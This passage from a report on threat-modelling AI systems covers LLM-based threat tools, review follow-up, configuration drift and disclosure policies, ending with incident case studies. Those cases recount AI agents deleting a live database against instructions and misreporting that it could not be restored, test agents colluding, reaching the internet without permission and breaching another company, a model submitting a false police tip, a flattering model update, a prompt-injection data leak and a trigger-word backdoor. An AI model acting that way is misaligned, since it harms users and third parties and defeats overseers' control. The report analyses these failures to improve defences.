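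A catalogue could also help less. Eurocontrol wrote its list for air traffic, whereas OWASP's is meant for banks, hospitals and shops alike. The equivalent for the retailer would be a list of what goes wrong with customer support agents, including old returns pages and discounts. The experiments also dealt with security, so a participant might have got no credit for noticing that two airports used different names for the same runway, even though this could cause an accident. Several of the retailer's worst problems involved no attacker either.

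The safest conclusion to carry over is that people with a catalogue still need time and someone to check that they have used the catalogue.

### Threat models written with AI

Language models can work through a long catalogue without fatigue affecting the work, and developers have built many tools that use them for this. Results range from excellent to poor, depending largely on what the researchers compared the tools with.

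Jedrzejewski and colleagues had complained that there was no agreed benchmark, and they planned to collect possible measures from the literature and discuss them with two security specialists. Members of the same team have since tried a more concrete test. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses two practice applications deliberately built with security flaws. One is a cloud system with seven flaws, and the other is a banking application with 63, ten of which are in its AI customer support.

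Adamov and colleagues gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications to their own tool, ThreMoLIA, and to Microsoft's older threat modelling tool. ThreMoLIA uses GPT-5, while Microsoft's tool applies STRIDE by fixed rules. For each known flaw, an expert then checked whether any proposed threat described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. For the bank's AI customer support chatbot, ThreMoLIA covered ten flaws and Microsoft's tool covered none. This result is the most relevant to the retailer, because the chatbot closely resembles the retailer's own agent.

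The figure of 65 is a best case because, for the bank, it combines two runs that used different amounts of documentation. When ThreMoLIA had only the data-flow diagram, it covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, which makes 53 out of 70 overall, or 76%. More documentation usually helped, but one run with extra material covered 52 of the bank's flaws, while a run with less covered 54. The Shostack + Friends blog also warns that small changes to a prompt that mean nothing to a person can alter a language model's answer a great deal, so a team that relies on such a tool has to test the tool as well.

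Adamov and colleagues did not count irrelevant threats. They argue that there is no upper limit to the number of valid threats in a system, and that a later step in ThreMoLIA removes the ones the model made up. Both points are true, but a tool that proposed every threat in every catalogue would still score close to 100% on their measure. Checking 300 proposed threats at five minutes each would take somebody at the retailer 25 hours.

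GPT-5 may also have seen both practice applications during training, since they are public. Adamov and colleagues renamed them, which would prevent recognition by name, but a model could still recall what is usually wrong with a practice banking application.

ThreMoLIA could have found the ten AI flaws because of its catalogues or because it uses GPT-5. It draws on ATLAS, OWASP's LLM list and several others, which Microsoft's tool does not, but GPT-5 was also trained on many descriptions of prompt injection. Adamov and colleagues could separate the two effects by running ThreMoLIA again without its catalogues. If it still found all ten flaws, the catalogues would have added nothing to this result.

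*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) collected 56 threat models from six AI tools for two systems that identify people by biometrics, and compared them with threat models by human novices and experts. The tools' output was somewhat similar to the human work, but their overall performance was low, and they were especially bad at finding the threats that experts had found.

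Better models may explain part of the gap between these studies, and the reference answers probably explain another part. The makers of a practice application fill it with well-known flaws for students to find, and language models have learned those flaws too. An expert's list includes threats that depend on how one particular system works. Mollaeefar and colleagues also used a program to match similar descriptions, which may have missed some matches that a person would have recognised. The wording of the prompts mattered about as much as the choice of model.

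Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues give examples of the weaker output in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*. One tool listed an instruction to log all successful and failed login attempts as a threat, although it is a control. They want a threat description to identify the design flaw, propose a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the system in question. "Prompt injection may occur" would do none of these, although an automatic scorer might well mark it as a match.

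Other researchers chose measures that are even weaker evidence of whether a review finds failures. *ThreatModeling-LLM* (2024) reports precision and recall above 0.70 for banking systems, where earlier tools had recall below 0.30, but it measures agreement with NIST's catalogue of security controls, so a high score shows that the tool is good at compliance. *Auspex* (2025) describes a tool whose users mostly agreed that it improved the experience of threat modelling, but Scandariato and colleagues' students were also fairly comfortable while missing most of the threats. The records behind Bandara and colleagues' ASTRIDE are computer-generated, so a tool that reproduces them perfectly has learned to predict what another program would output for a diagram.

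Extra training on a specialist field does not reliably fix this. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, asked language models to sort threats to 5G phone networks into STRIDE's categories. Models adapted to telecommunications or security did not consistently beat general ones. Larger models usually did better, though not well enough to rely on. Sorting known threats is also easier than finding new ones.

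Running several models together looks more promising. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that having several AI agents imitate a group discussion could make the resulting lists of privacy threats more accurate and complete. Models that ran on local computers did about as well as those in the cloud, which matters to a company that doesn't want to share its system diagram.

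### Can people tell a real threat from a bogus one?

A team using such a tool still has to decide which of its suggestions are real. In their 2024 pilot, Mbaka and Tuma gave 41 students 20 threats to judge, half real and half bogus. The threats concerned two ordinary software development tasks, updating code on GitHub and deploying a program on Kubernetes. Students had a data-flow diagram, access to ChatGPT-3.5, both, or neither.

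| Help | Real threats accepted, of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, of 10 | Correct judgements, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column follows from the other two. Tossing a coin would give ten correct judgements on average, so the students with the most help did barely better than chance. Those who had only ChatGPT did about as well overall as those with no help, but they accepted more threats, both real and bogus.

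Each group had about ten students, so the differences could easily be luck. ChatGPT-3.5 is also several generations old. A current model would give better advice, so students who followed it blindly would get more answers right, but they would be no better at noticing its mistakes. Most of the students who used ChatGPT knew little about security, so the pilot can't show whether an experienced engineer would have been more sceptical. The researchers also wrote the threats themselves, and threats made up by a language model might be easier or harder to spot.

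The diagram's poor result is surprising, since nearly every method of threat modelling begins with one. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, tested this again with 98 students in two countries. Students who also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, judged threats no better with a data-flow diagram than without it, though they thought it was more useful. A diagram may still be worth drawing for the threats people discover while drawing it, as when the retailer's team saw that the order lookup and the reply together could leak an address.

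One of the bogus threats in the pilot shows why this task is hard. An attacker with no special rights submits malicious code to a project on GitHub. Mbaka and Tuma count this as bogus because the project's owner can set rules that protect the code. Whether the threat is real for a given company therefore depends on whether somebody has switched those rules on, and a reviewer is unlikely to learn that from a diagram or a chatbot. The retailer's developer had a similar question about images in the staff console and answered it with a ten-minute test.

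## Are findings acted on, and does the review still fit the system after launch?

The ten-minute test of the staff console protected customers only after somebody switched off the automatic images, and that protection will end if a later update switches them back on. Field studies of ordinary software describe one organisation that acted quickly on such findings and several that did not.

### New York's cyber command

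New York City Cyber Command defends a city government with more than 300,000 employees. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught threat modelling to 25 of the command's 67 staff, none of whom had used it before (*The Battle for New York*). Each person attended a one-hour class and then a one-hour individual session. They used Center of Gravity, a method borrowed from military planning. The participant names the one asset the job depends on, works out what that asset needs to function, asks what could take those things away, and writes a plan to protect them. The exercise took 37 minutes on average.

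The 25 people proposed 147 measures. They said 36% of these were already in place, 31% would improve existing defences and 33% were new. Within a week, six of the 25 had listed urgent priorities on a meeting-room wall, and staff worked through them in two-week periods. After 120 days the command had introduced eight categories of control, and the researchers could measure the results of three.

| Control | What staff did | What happened in 120 days |
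|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | Installed it on 1,331 machines that nobody had been watching | It picked up 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| Second login step | Required it for 80 accounts | It stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts |
| Bug bounty | Invited outsiders to look for flaws for 24 hours | Seventeen researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server |

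The five accounts are the most convincing result, because an attacker who fails at the second step has normally got past the first. Without the new control, these attackers would probably have got in. The 541 attempts are harder to interpret because some might have failed anyway, although the engineer in charge of the monitoring software said all of them could have led to a successful attack or put a system out of action.

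The study had no comparison group, and its participants were volunteers. Partway through the study, the city also created Cyber Command by mayoral order, and Cyber Command absorbed the division where the research had begun. A new security organisation might well have bought monitoring software that year even without training in threat modelling.

Most of the measures were standard, such as the second login step. Stevens and colleagues consider this important because the city lacked these measures even though it had been following the applicable compliance standards. A sceptic could answer that a one-page checklist would have produced the same controls faster. Center of Gravity also doesn't use a published catalogue, so the study is better evidence for reviewing a system and acting on the results than for OWASP's list or ATLAS.

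It also doesn't give the share of findings that people act on, which is an input to the formula for catching failures. After 30 days, 21 of the 25 participants (84%) said they had implemented at least one of their measures, but this doesn't show how many measures were implemented. About 94 of the 147 measures were new or improved on something, and if the 21 people had implemented only one each, that would be less than a quarter of the 94.

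### How findings get lost

Other organisations have done less. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 13 security specialists at seven large organisations in sectors such as finance, transport and energy. *Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues, 2018) is based on observations of eight sessions at a company with fewer than 100 employees, whose five teams make ticketing and travel-planning software. Most of the Dutch interviewees promote threat modelling where they work, so their complaints about what happens after the modelling are more believable than their praise.

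The most common complaint is that nobody is clearly responsible for acting on the findings. In the Dutch organisations, security staff follow up a few severe problems and leave the rest to the team that built the system. A product owner decides what that team works on next, and one interviewee said theirs "doesn't think that's exciting enough right now". Managers rarely attend the sessions and do not follow up consistently. Fixes that involve two teams are harder still, because each team may assume that the other is dealing with the problem. This could easily have happened with the retailer's three-for-two problem, since one team runs the refund service and another records the discounts.

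Reviews also come too late. Several Dutch security teams were working through a backlog of high-risk systems that were already live, where a design flaw can be difficult or impossible to fix. All the products that Cruzes and colleagues followed were in maintenance, and developers didn't know when they would find time to address threats in parts they had declared finished. By contrast, one Dutch organisation did its threat modelling while it was still buying a system, and interviewees credit this with preventing a later ransomware attack.

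Some findings are too vague to fix. Cruzes and colleagues asked one developer in each team to write up the threats after the meeting, and sometimes had to ask many times. The meetings had said little about likelihood, impact or remedies, because discussing them would have taken too long. In New York, two senior managers judged that 9 of the 25 plans were not detailed enough to carry out. One plan included "Better change control. Better roll back procedures." No test can show that "better" has been achieved, so such an item stays open until someone closes it without evidence of a fix. The retailer's rule that a 21st refund must fail can be tested, which makes it much harder to close without doing the work.

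A team can also accept a risk without deciding to. A product owner who ranks the same fix below new features at every planning meeting has accepted the risk, but no document records who accepted it, why, or how much risk they accepted. The team is also unlikely to have a good estimate of the risk. One Dutch interviewee thought development teams would be "guessing" at its size even if the security team gave them a way to calculate it.

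Penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with permission, gives the Dutch organisations a second chance to address problems, because it tends to find those that a team had left unresolved. But the tests come even later, and a tester looking for break-ins would probably not try returning three discounted jumpers one at a time.

Many of the Dutch interviewees oppose making threat modelling compulsory. They fear that teams would just tick boxes, or stop writing problems down to avoid having to fix them. This is a good argument for letting people choose how they look for threats, but a weaker one for leaving the follow-up voluntary, because follow-up is already mostly voluntary at these organisations and they say it works badly. A company could let each team run its own kind of session and still require an owner, a date and a test for every finding.

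None of these studies concerned teams that build AI. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked who could access the models and training data, but not what had happened to past findings. They concluded that attacks studied in academic research often assume more access than outsiders have in practice, which is useful when ranking threats.

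AI teams could be worse than others at acting on findings, because many of their fixes depend on the model's supplier. Dutch interviewees had the same trouble with externally hosted software, where solving a problem meant opening a ticket and exchanging long emails. But a developer can often remove an agent's access to a tool within an afternoon, without waiting for the supplier.

### Why prevention is hard to measure

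One of the Dutch specialists called the value of threat modelling "an article of faith". When a review prevents a failure, there is no incident to report. If the retailer's refund service refuses a 21st refund, the log shows one refused request, which could have come from a thief or from an honest customer on a busy day. If the retailer had dropped the email feature altogether, there would be no log.

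Counting incidents can make a good review look harmful. New York recorded no intrusion attempts on its 1,331 unwatched machines before the training and 541 afterwards, but the attackers had probably been there all along.

Comparing companies that review their systems with companies that don't has a different problem. Companies that do reviews probably have more security staff, more experienced engineers and more cautious managers, so they would have fewer failures even if the reviews were useless. They probably also keep better records of failures, which would make their figures look worse.

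A lottery could separate these effects. The Dutch security teams already have more development teams to help than they can manage, so some have to wait. A company in that position could choose the order by lottery, and the teams still waiting would be a fair comparison group. A second lottery could assign half of the reviewed teams to get only a report, and the other half to get the same kind of report plus an owner, a deadline and a test for each finding. If the second half did better, the difference would show how much following up helped.

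All the systems would need the same logging from the first day, to avoid New York's problem. Outside testers would attack every system on fixed dates without knowing which had been reviewed. Anyone who learned of a dangerous flaw in a system still awaiting review would have to report it, which is right even though it would blur the comparison a little.

The main obstacle is size. Suppose 20% of unreviewed systems suffer a serious failure within six months and a review halves that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly this many systems:

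7.84 × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

That is almost 400 systems for one comparison and nearly 600 for all three groups, so several companies would have to take part. Teams in the same building also share lessons, which makes the groups more alike and increases the number of systems needed. Researchers could use fewer systems if they counted successful test attacks instead of real failures, since several attacks can succeed against one system.

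### What changes after the sign-off

Tuma and Mbaka point out that the assumptions a threat model depends on are often implicit and can stop being true as a project develops. They cite an earlier study of students using STRIDE, in which most assumptions were used either to justify a threat or to rule one out. When an assumption that ruled out a threat stops being true, the threat becomes possible again, but nobody is looking for it because the team has already dismissed it.

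The retailer has already listed some changes that reopen its review. Someone still has to notice when one happens, and the best way to notice depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Assumption that breaks | Trigger for reopening the review |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the model | The model that passed the tests is the one answering customers | A new version number, or a different result when the tests run again each week |
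| A developer adds a tool or data source | The diagram shows every way in for strangers' text and every way out for data | Any edit to the agent's list of tools, sources or permissions |
| Customers find new uses | People ask about products, orders and returns | A monthly reading of 200 conversations finds more than a handful on other subjects |
| The running settings differ from the tested ones | The team tested what it launched | A daily comparison with the settings recorded at sign-off |

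The second is the easiest to automate, because a developer has to edit a file and the software that publishes the change can block it until the review's owner agrees. None of the seven Dutch organisations had anything like this. Their specialists agreed that threat modelling should be continuous, but most teams did it once. The developers observed by Cruzes and colleagues thought they might do it again "maybe in one year or something", and the researchers admit they couldn't give a clear answer either.

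New uses are the hardest to catch because they don't change any files. Suppose parents start asking the retailer's assistant whether a jumper is safe for a child with a wool allergy. The model, tools and instructions are the same as on launch day, but a wrong answer can now hurt someone, and the team scored wrong answers assuming they would cost the price of a coat. The team would notice the new use only if someone read the conversations or a program sorted them by subject.

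Sometimes the review doesn't fit the system from the start. The developers in the agile teams said they did not really know how some older parts of their systems worked, and had little confidence that the diagrams matched the code.

### Whether anyone notices a different configuration

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a team's ordinary tests would reveal a change in the running system. They used small open models and 120 tasks, such as answering a question from a document, applying a policy and refusing to reveal a secret. They changed one part of the system at a time and scored the answers, first with fixed rules and then with a language model, GPT-5-nano, as the judge.

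| What they changed | Answers accepted by fixed rules | Answers accepted by GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| The model | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| The developer's instructions | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| The description or choice of tools | 92.7% | 95.0% |
| The retrieved documents or how the system fetches them | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Supporting software | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| Processing of the answer afterwards | 61.9% | 77.4% |

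On average, the rules accepted 88.6% of answers from the altered systems, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%. Swapping the model is probably the most relevant change for a company that rents one. In a single run of 120 questions, the drop from 97.6% to 95.2% is three more wrong answers, which most teams would attribute to chance. In one swap, the replacement model scored higher than the original, so a dashboard would have shown an improvement.

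The 94.1% does not estimate how often ordinary updates go unnoticed, because Su and colleagues designed their changes to leave the tested answers mostly intact. Accepting a correct answer from an altered system is also not a mistake. GPT-5-nano was more lenient than the rules with the unaltered system too, but it separated the two systems less well, with a gap of 5.6 percentage points instead of 9.0. When the researchers asked it directly to flag answers that seemed to come from an altered system, it flagged 54% of those from the unaltered system and 53% of those produced under changed instructions.

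A better judge would not remove the underlying limit. Let ε be the average difference between the two systems' outputs on the test questions, from 0 if they behave identically to 1 if they never overlap. Let the test's edge be how much more likely it is to raise the alarm for the changed system than for the unchanged one. For N independent test questions,

edge ≤ N × ε

With 120 questions and an ε of 0.001, the edge is at most 0.12. If ε is 0, the edge is 0 however many questions the team asks. A change can still matter a great deal for questions outside the test. Su and colleagues deliberately sabotaged a system so that it made the same decisions as the original on every ordinary task but gave harmful answers to 81% of 58 questions containing a trigger word. An innocent update could have a milder version of the same effect, for instance in a language the tests leave out.

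The alternative is to compare the system's parts instead of its answers. At sign-off, a program calculates a short code from each part, such as the instructions or the list of tools. If anyone later changes even one character, a new calculation gives a different code. In the main experiment, this comparison detected every altered system without querying it.

The comparison detects changes only in the parts on the list. When Su and colleagues raised the setting that controls how random the model's answers are, a third of the answers changed, but the comparison found nothing because that setting wasn't listed. The retailer's sign-off form has the same gap, since it records the model, the instructions and the tools but no settings. The comparison also raises false alarms. Rewording the instructions triggered one even though every decision stayed the same, and a team that gets such an alarm every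 week may start to ignore it.

A company that rents its model cannot calculate a code for the model and has to trust the provider's version number. The retailer therefore needs to run a daily comparison of the parts it controls and also rerun its tests in case the provider has changed something without announcing it.

### What outsiders report, and what vendors refuse to hear

People outside the organisation can find problems that its reviewers missed, as New York's bug bounty showed in a single day. They examine the running system, so an outdated diagram doesn't mislead them. But they need somewhere to report problems, and Piao and colleagues found that many companies that sell AI products accept only some kinds of report. The table shows how often the companies' disclosure policies accepted or excluded each kind as of August 2025.

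| Subject of the report | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the vendor's model | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safety training) | 3 | 8 |

The counts are small because few of the 264 companies mention AI problems. Of the rest, 115 accepted reports of some kind but didn't mention AI, so a researcher has to guess whether AI problems are covered. Piao and colleagues class 103 as restrictive, but most of those had no channel for reports, so few companies were actively turning AI findings away.

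Whether a report is accepted may depend on its wording. Someone who writes "I can read another customer's order" is reporting access to other people's data, which no policy in the study excluded. If they describe the same leak by its cause, as in "The model obeyed an instruction in an email", several policies would exclude the report.

Eight policies exclude problems with no demonstrable security impact, and seven exclude behaviour that the vendor considers normal for a language model. Google says a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. These are fair reasons not to pay a bounty, which is meant to reward people for finding flaws that a company can fix.

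Five policies exclude problems that a researcher cannot reproduce reliably. This is harder to defend for AI, because a model that follows the instructions in one hostile email out of fifty would look fine in most demonstrations, yet an attacker can keep sending emails until one works. Vendors would do better to ask for a success rate over a stated number of attempts.

The exclusions also cover many of the kinds of failure that become public. Piao and colleagues matched 320 recorded incidents to 47 of the vendors and found that most concerned what the systems had said or shown, whereas the policies concentrate on technical flaws. A vendor may still accept a report that its bounty programme excludes. Google, for example, has a separate channel for reports of abuse, and Anthropic asks for reports of safety problems in its models. The policies also change often, so some of these exclusions may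 have gone. The researchers counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025.

The retailer needs its own reporting address, because a model provider can't fix an outdated returns page. The retailer should invite reports of wrong answers as well as break-ins, and promise not to sue people who test the assistant in good faith. Two thirds of the policies that mention AI include some such protection, compared with 18% of the others. Most useful reports will probably reach the returns desk rather than the security page, from customers asking why the assistant promised them ninety days. The desk needs a quick way to pass these reports to the person who owns the threat model.

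## Real failures traced back through the review

When the returns desk reports a wrong promise, the owner of the retailer's threat model can check whether the team had listed that failure, how they scored it and who was supposed to fix it. Outsiders can sometimes do the same for a large company's failure, but only as far as the company has published details of its review. OpenAI described step by step the checks it ran before one bad launch, but almost nothing is public about how Replit, which sells a coding agent, reviewed its product before the agent deleted a customer's data. Some answers in the five cases below are therefore "not known".

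### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and began withdrawing the update the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. Automated tests measured skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly tested for harm that a malicious user could do. Finally, a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI recorded their ratings and how they used it.

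No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few testers' impressions against the update's good scores and chose to launch it, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 lists the risk only broadly, in an entry on how people and AI systems interact that covers over-reliance and emotional entanglement. The testers partly identified the problem. The clearest failure was in prioritising, because the results of the user trial outweighed the testers' unease.

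That trial was weak evidence about this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The trial measured much the same kind of approval. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good for the user. Each change had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

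The fifth condition is doubtful too. OpenAI says people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of a year earlier. A model that flatters its users could do much more harm to someone asking whether to leave a marriage than to someone asking how to word an email.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. The second promise is probably more useful, because the next odd behaviour may be something other than sycophancy that only the testers notice.

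### EchoLeak, a listed risk that reached production

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. A flaw in it meant that one hostile email could make it leak private data from them without anyone clicking anything. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the security firm Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates Microsoft's fixes to May, so the flaw seems to have stayed in a live product for about four months after Microsoft heard of it.

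The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives EchoLeak's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. EchoLeak is therefore a failure only in the sense that a real system behaved in a way it wasn't intended to.

The risk was already well known. Prompt injection was first on OWASP's list, sensitive information disclosure was second, and Willison had already seen this type of leak in a dozen other products. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft classified EchoLeak more broadly, as injection, a general weakness in which one program passes on text that another interprets as commands. The same entry marks Copilot as a service that only Microsoft hosts, so customers could not have repaired the flaw themselves even if they had read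 every catalogue.

Microsoft had also identified the general threat and acted on it. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that Copilot already had a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, but the attack succeeded anyway. It is not known whether Microsoft's reviewers had considered this particular route.

This case shows a weakness in the five conditions. They treat a threat as dealt with once somebody has acted on it, but a control can be in place and still fail. The formula for the share of failures that a review catches needs one more factor, the probability that the control works:

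P(caught) = [earlier result] × P(control works | acted on and still valid)

In the invented example, the review caught about 37% of failures. If only seven in ten controls worked, that would fall to 26%.

A classifier, like other controls that depend on a model, may miss some attacks. Microsoft could not simply limit what Copilot can read, as the retailer did with its order records, because companies buy it largely to have it read their private documents alongside their mail.

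### The agent that deleted a production database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to make no changes without permission. According to Lemkin's posts at the time, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and about as many companies. It also incorrectly reported that the data could not be restored.

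Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly that this should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating each customer's development database from the live one, and said it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any.

OWASP's 2025 list covered this failure under excessive agency. One example in that entry closely matches it: a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. Separating development from production is a standard precaution in ordinary software, so a team might have thought of it without any AI catalogue.

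The fourth condition visibly failed, because no effective control was in place. The reason it was missing is not known. Replit's staff may have overlooked the threat, given it a low score, or left the fix for later. A company would need better reviewers in the first case, better scoring in the second, and an owner with a deadline in the third, so the public record gives little guidance on what to change.

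A professional programmer could fairly be expected to keep the agent away from live data, but Replit sells the agent to people who are not programmers and may never have heard of this precaution. Lemkin used the one control an ordinary customer would think of, which was to tell the agent what not to do. As with the retailer's refund limits, though, only ordinary software could have enforced that instruction.

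### A test that broke into another company

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified the intruders as its own models. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, though its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

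OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, partly to decide which safeguards they would need before release. Agents that were supposed to work separately began to exchange messages, reached the internet without permission, and looked for answers to the test in other companies' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release.

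According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, counts about 700 agents in the attack. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

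Both the public catalogues and OpenAI's own frameworks covered the risk. OWASP had listed "rogue agents" and "identity and privilege abuse" seven months earlier, and OpenAI's frameworks included cyber offence and loss of control. OpenAI had also tested the isolated environment the agents ran in.

OpenAI had run the test without the standing instructions, automatic reviews of risky actions and safety classifiers that protect customers who use its models. It had also left out the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, although it already used them on most of its staff's coding agents. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A review of the finished product would have examined this much safer setup.

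People at OpenAI did notice parts of the problem in time:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the test and decided that they did not need to stop it.
- On July 4 the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume.
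- On July 19 another alert led to a wider investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the test.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. So the team that found the threat was not the one making the decisions. Prioritising failed on June 27, when the decision-makers let the test continue. The fixes in early July solved only part of the problem, and the agents were back on the internet within days.

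The test itself also gave reason for concern, because 198 of its 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed with each other during the break-in. A reviewer who had asked what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task might have found the threat without knowing anything about hacking. Leveson and Thomas's method encourages such questions.

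### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's case was far milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action Claude took on real sites during tests and staff use. It ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that should have required a fee or an access token, and bypassed the limits of its own web tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal.

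On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was about the homicide and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

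Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions amount to a small threat list, and their author had evidently considered what could go wrong on a stranger's website. But they did not forbid submitting forms, so the second condition failed for this threat. The category "excessive agency" fits the case well enough in hindsight, but it would not have led many reviewers to think of a police tip line.

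Anthropic could instead have listed the few actions Claude was allowed to take and refused everything else, as Stevens recommends for tool calls. That would have made the test less useful, because its purpose was to have Claude attempt varied tasks on unfamiliar pages. Using copies of the pages on Anthropic's own computers would have kept most of the variety and harmed nobody, though it takes work to make a copied form behave like the original.

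According to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits. The company adds that customers give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, so clear instructions cannot be the only defence. This is a good reason to take even the harmless cases seriously, since a customer's agent could meet the same form.

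### Why a review at launch does not cover testing

Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for nine months when it wrote to the police, so whatever review Anthropic did before release was long finished. But that review concerned a model for customers, and the program that sent the model to random webpages was a different system with its own risks. The research model at OpenAI was never going to be launched as a product.

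Testing poses a further difficulty because it is part of the review. A laboratory has to run a model without safeguards to find out how dangerous it is, before anyone knows which safeguards are necessary. If the laboratory reviews threats only after testing, it will already have run the model in its riskiest configuration without a review.

Written policy left some of this open. The risk process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models released outside the company, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the older *Preparedness Framework* does apply to internally deployed models. A model being tested is arguably not deployed externally or internally, since nobody is using it for work.

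Outside testers had the same gap. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) concerns a hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice, and the safeguards of Anthropic's released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate is a good guide to how much can go wrong in a test, but not to how Claude behaves for ordinary customers, who do not ask it to break into networks with its safeguards disabled.

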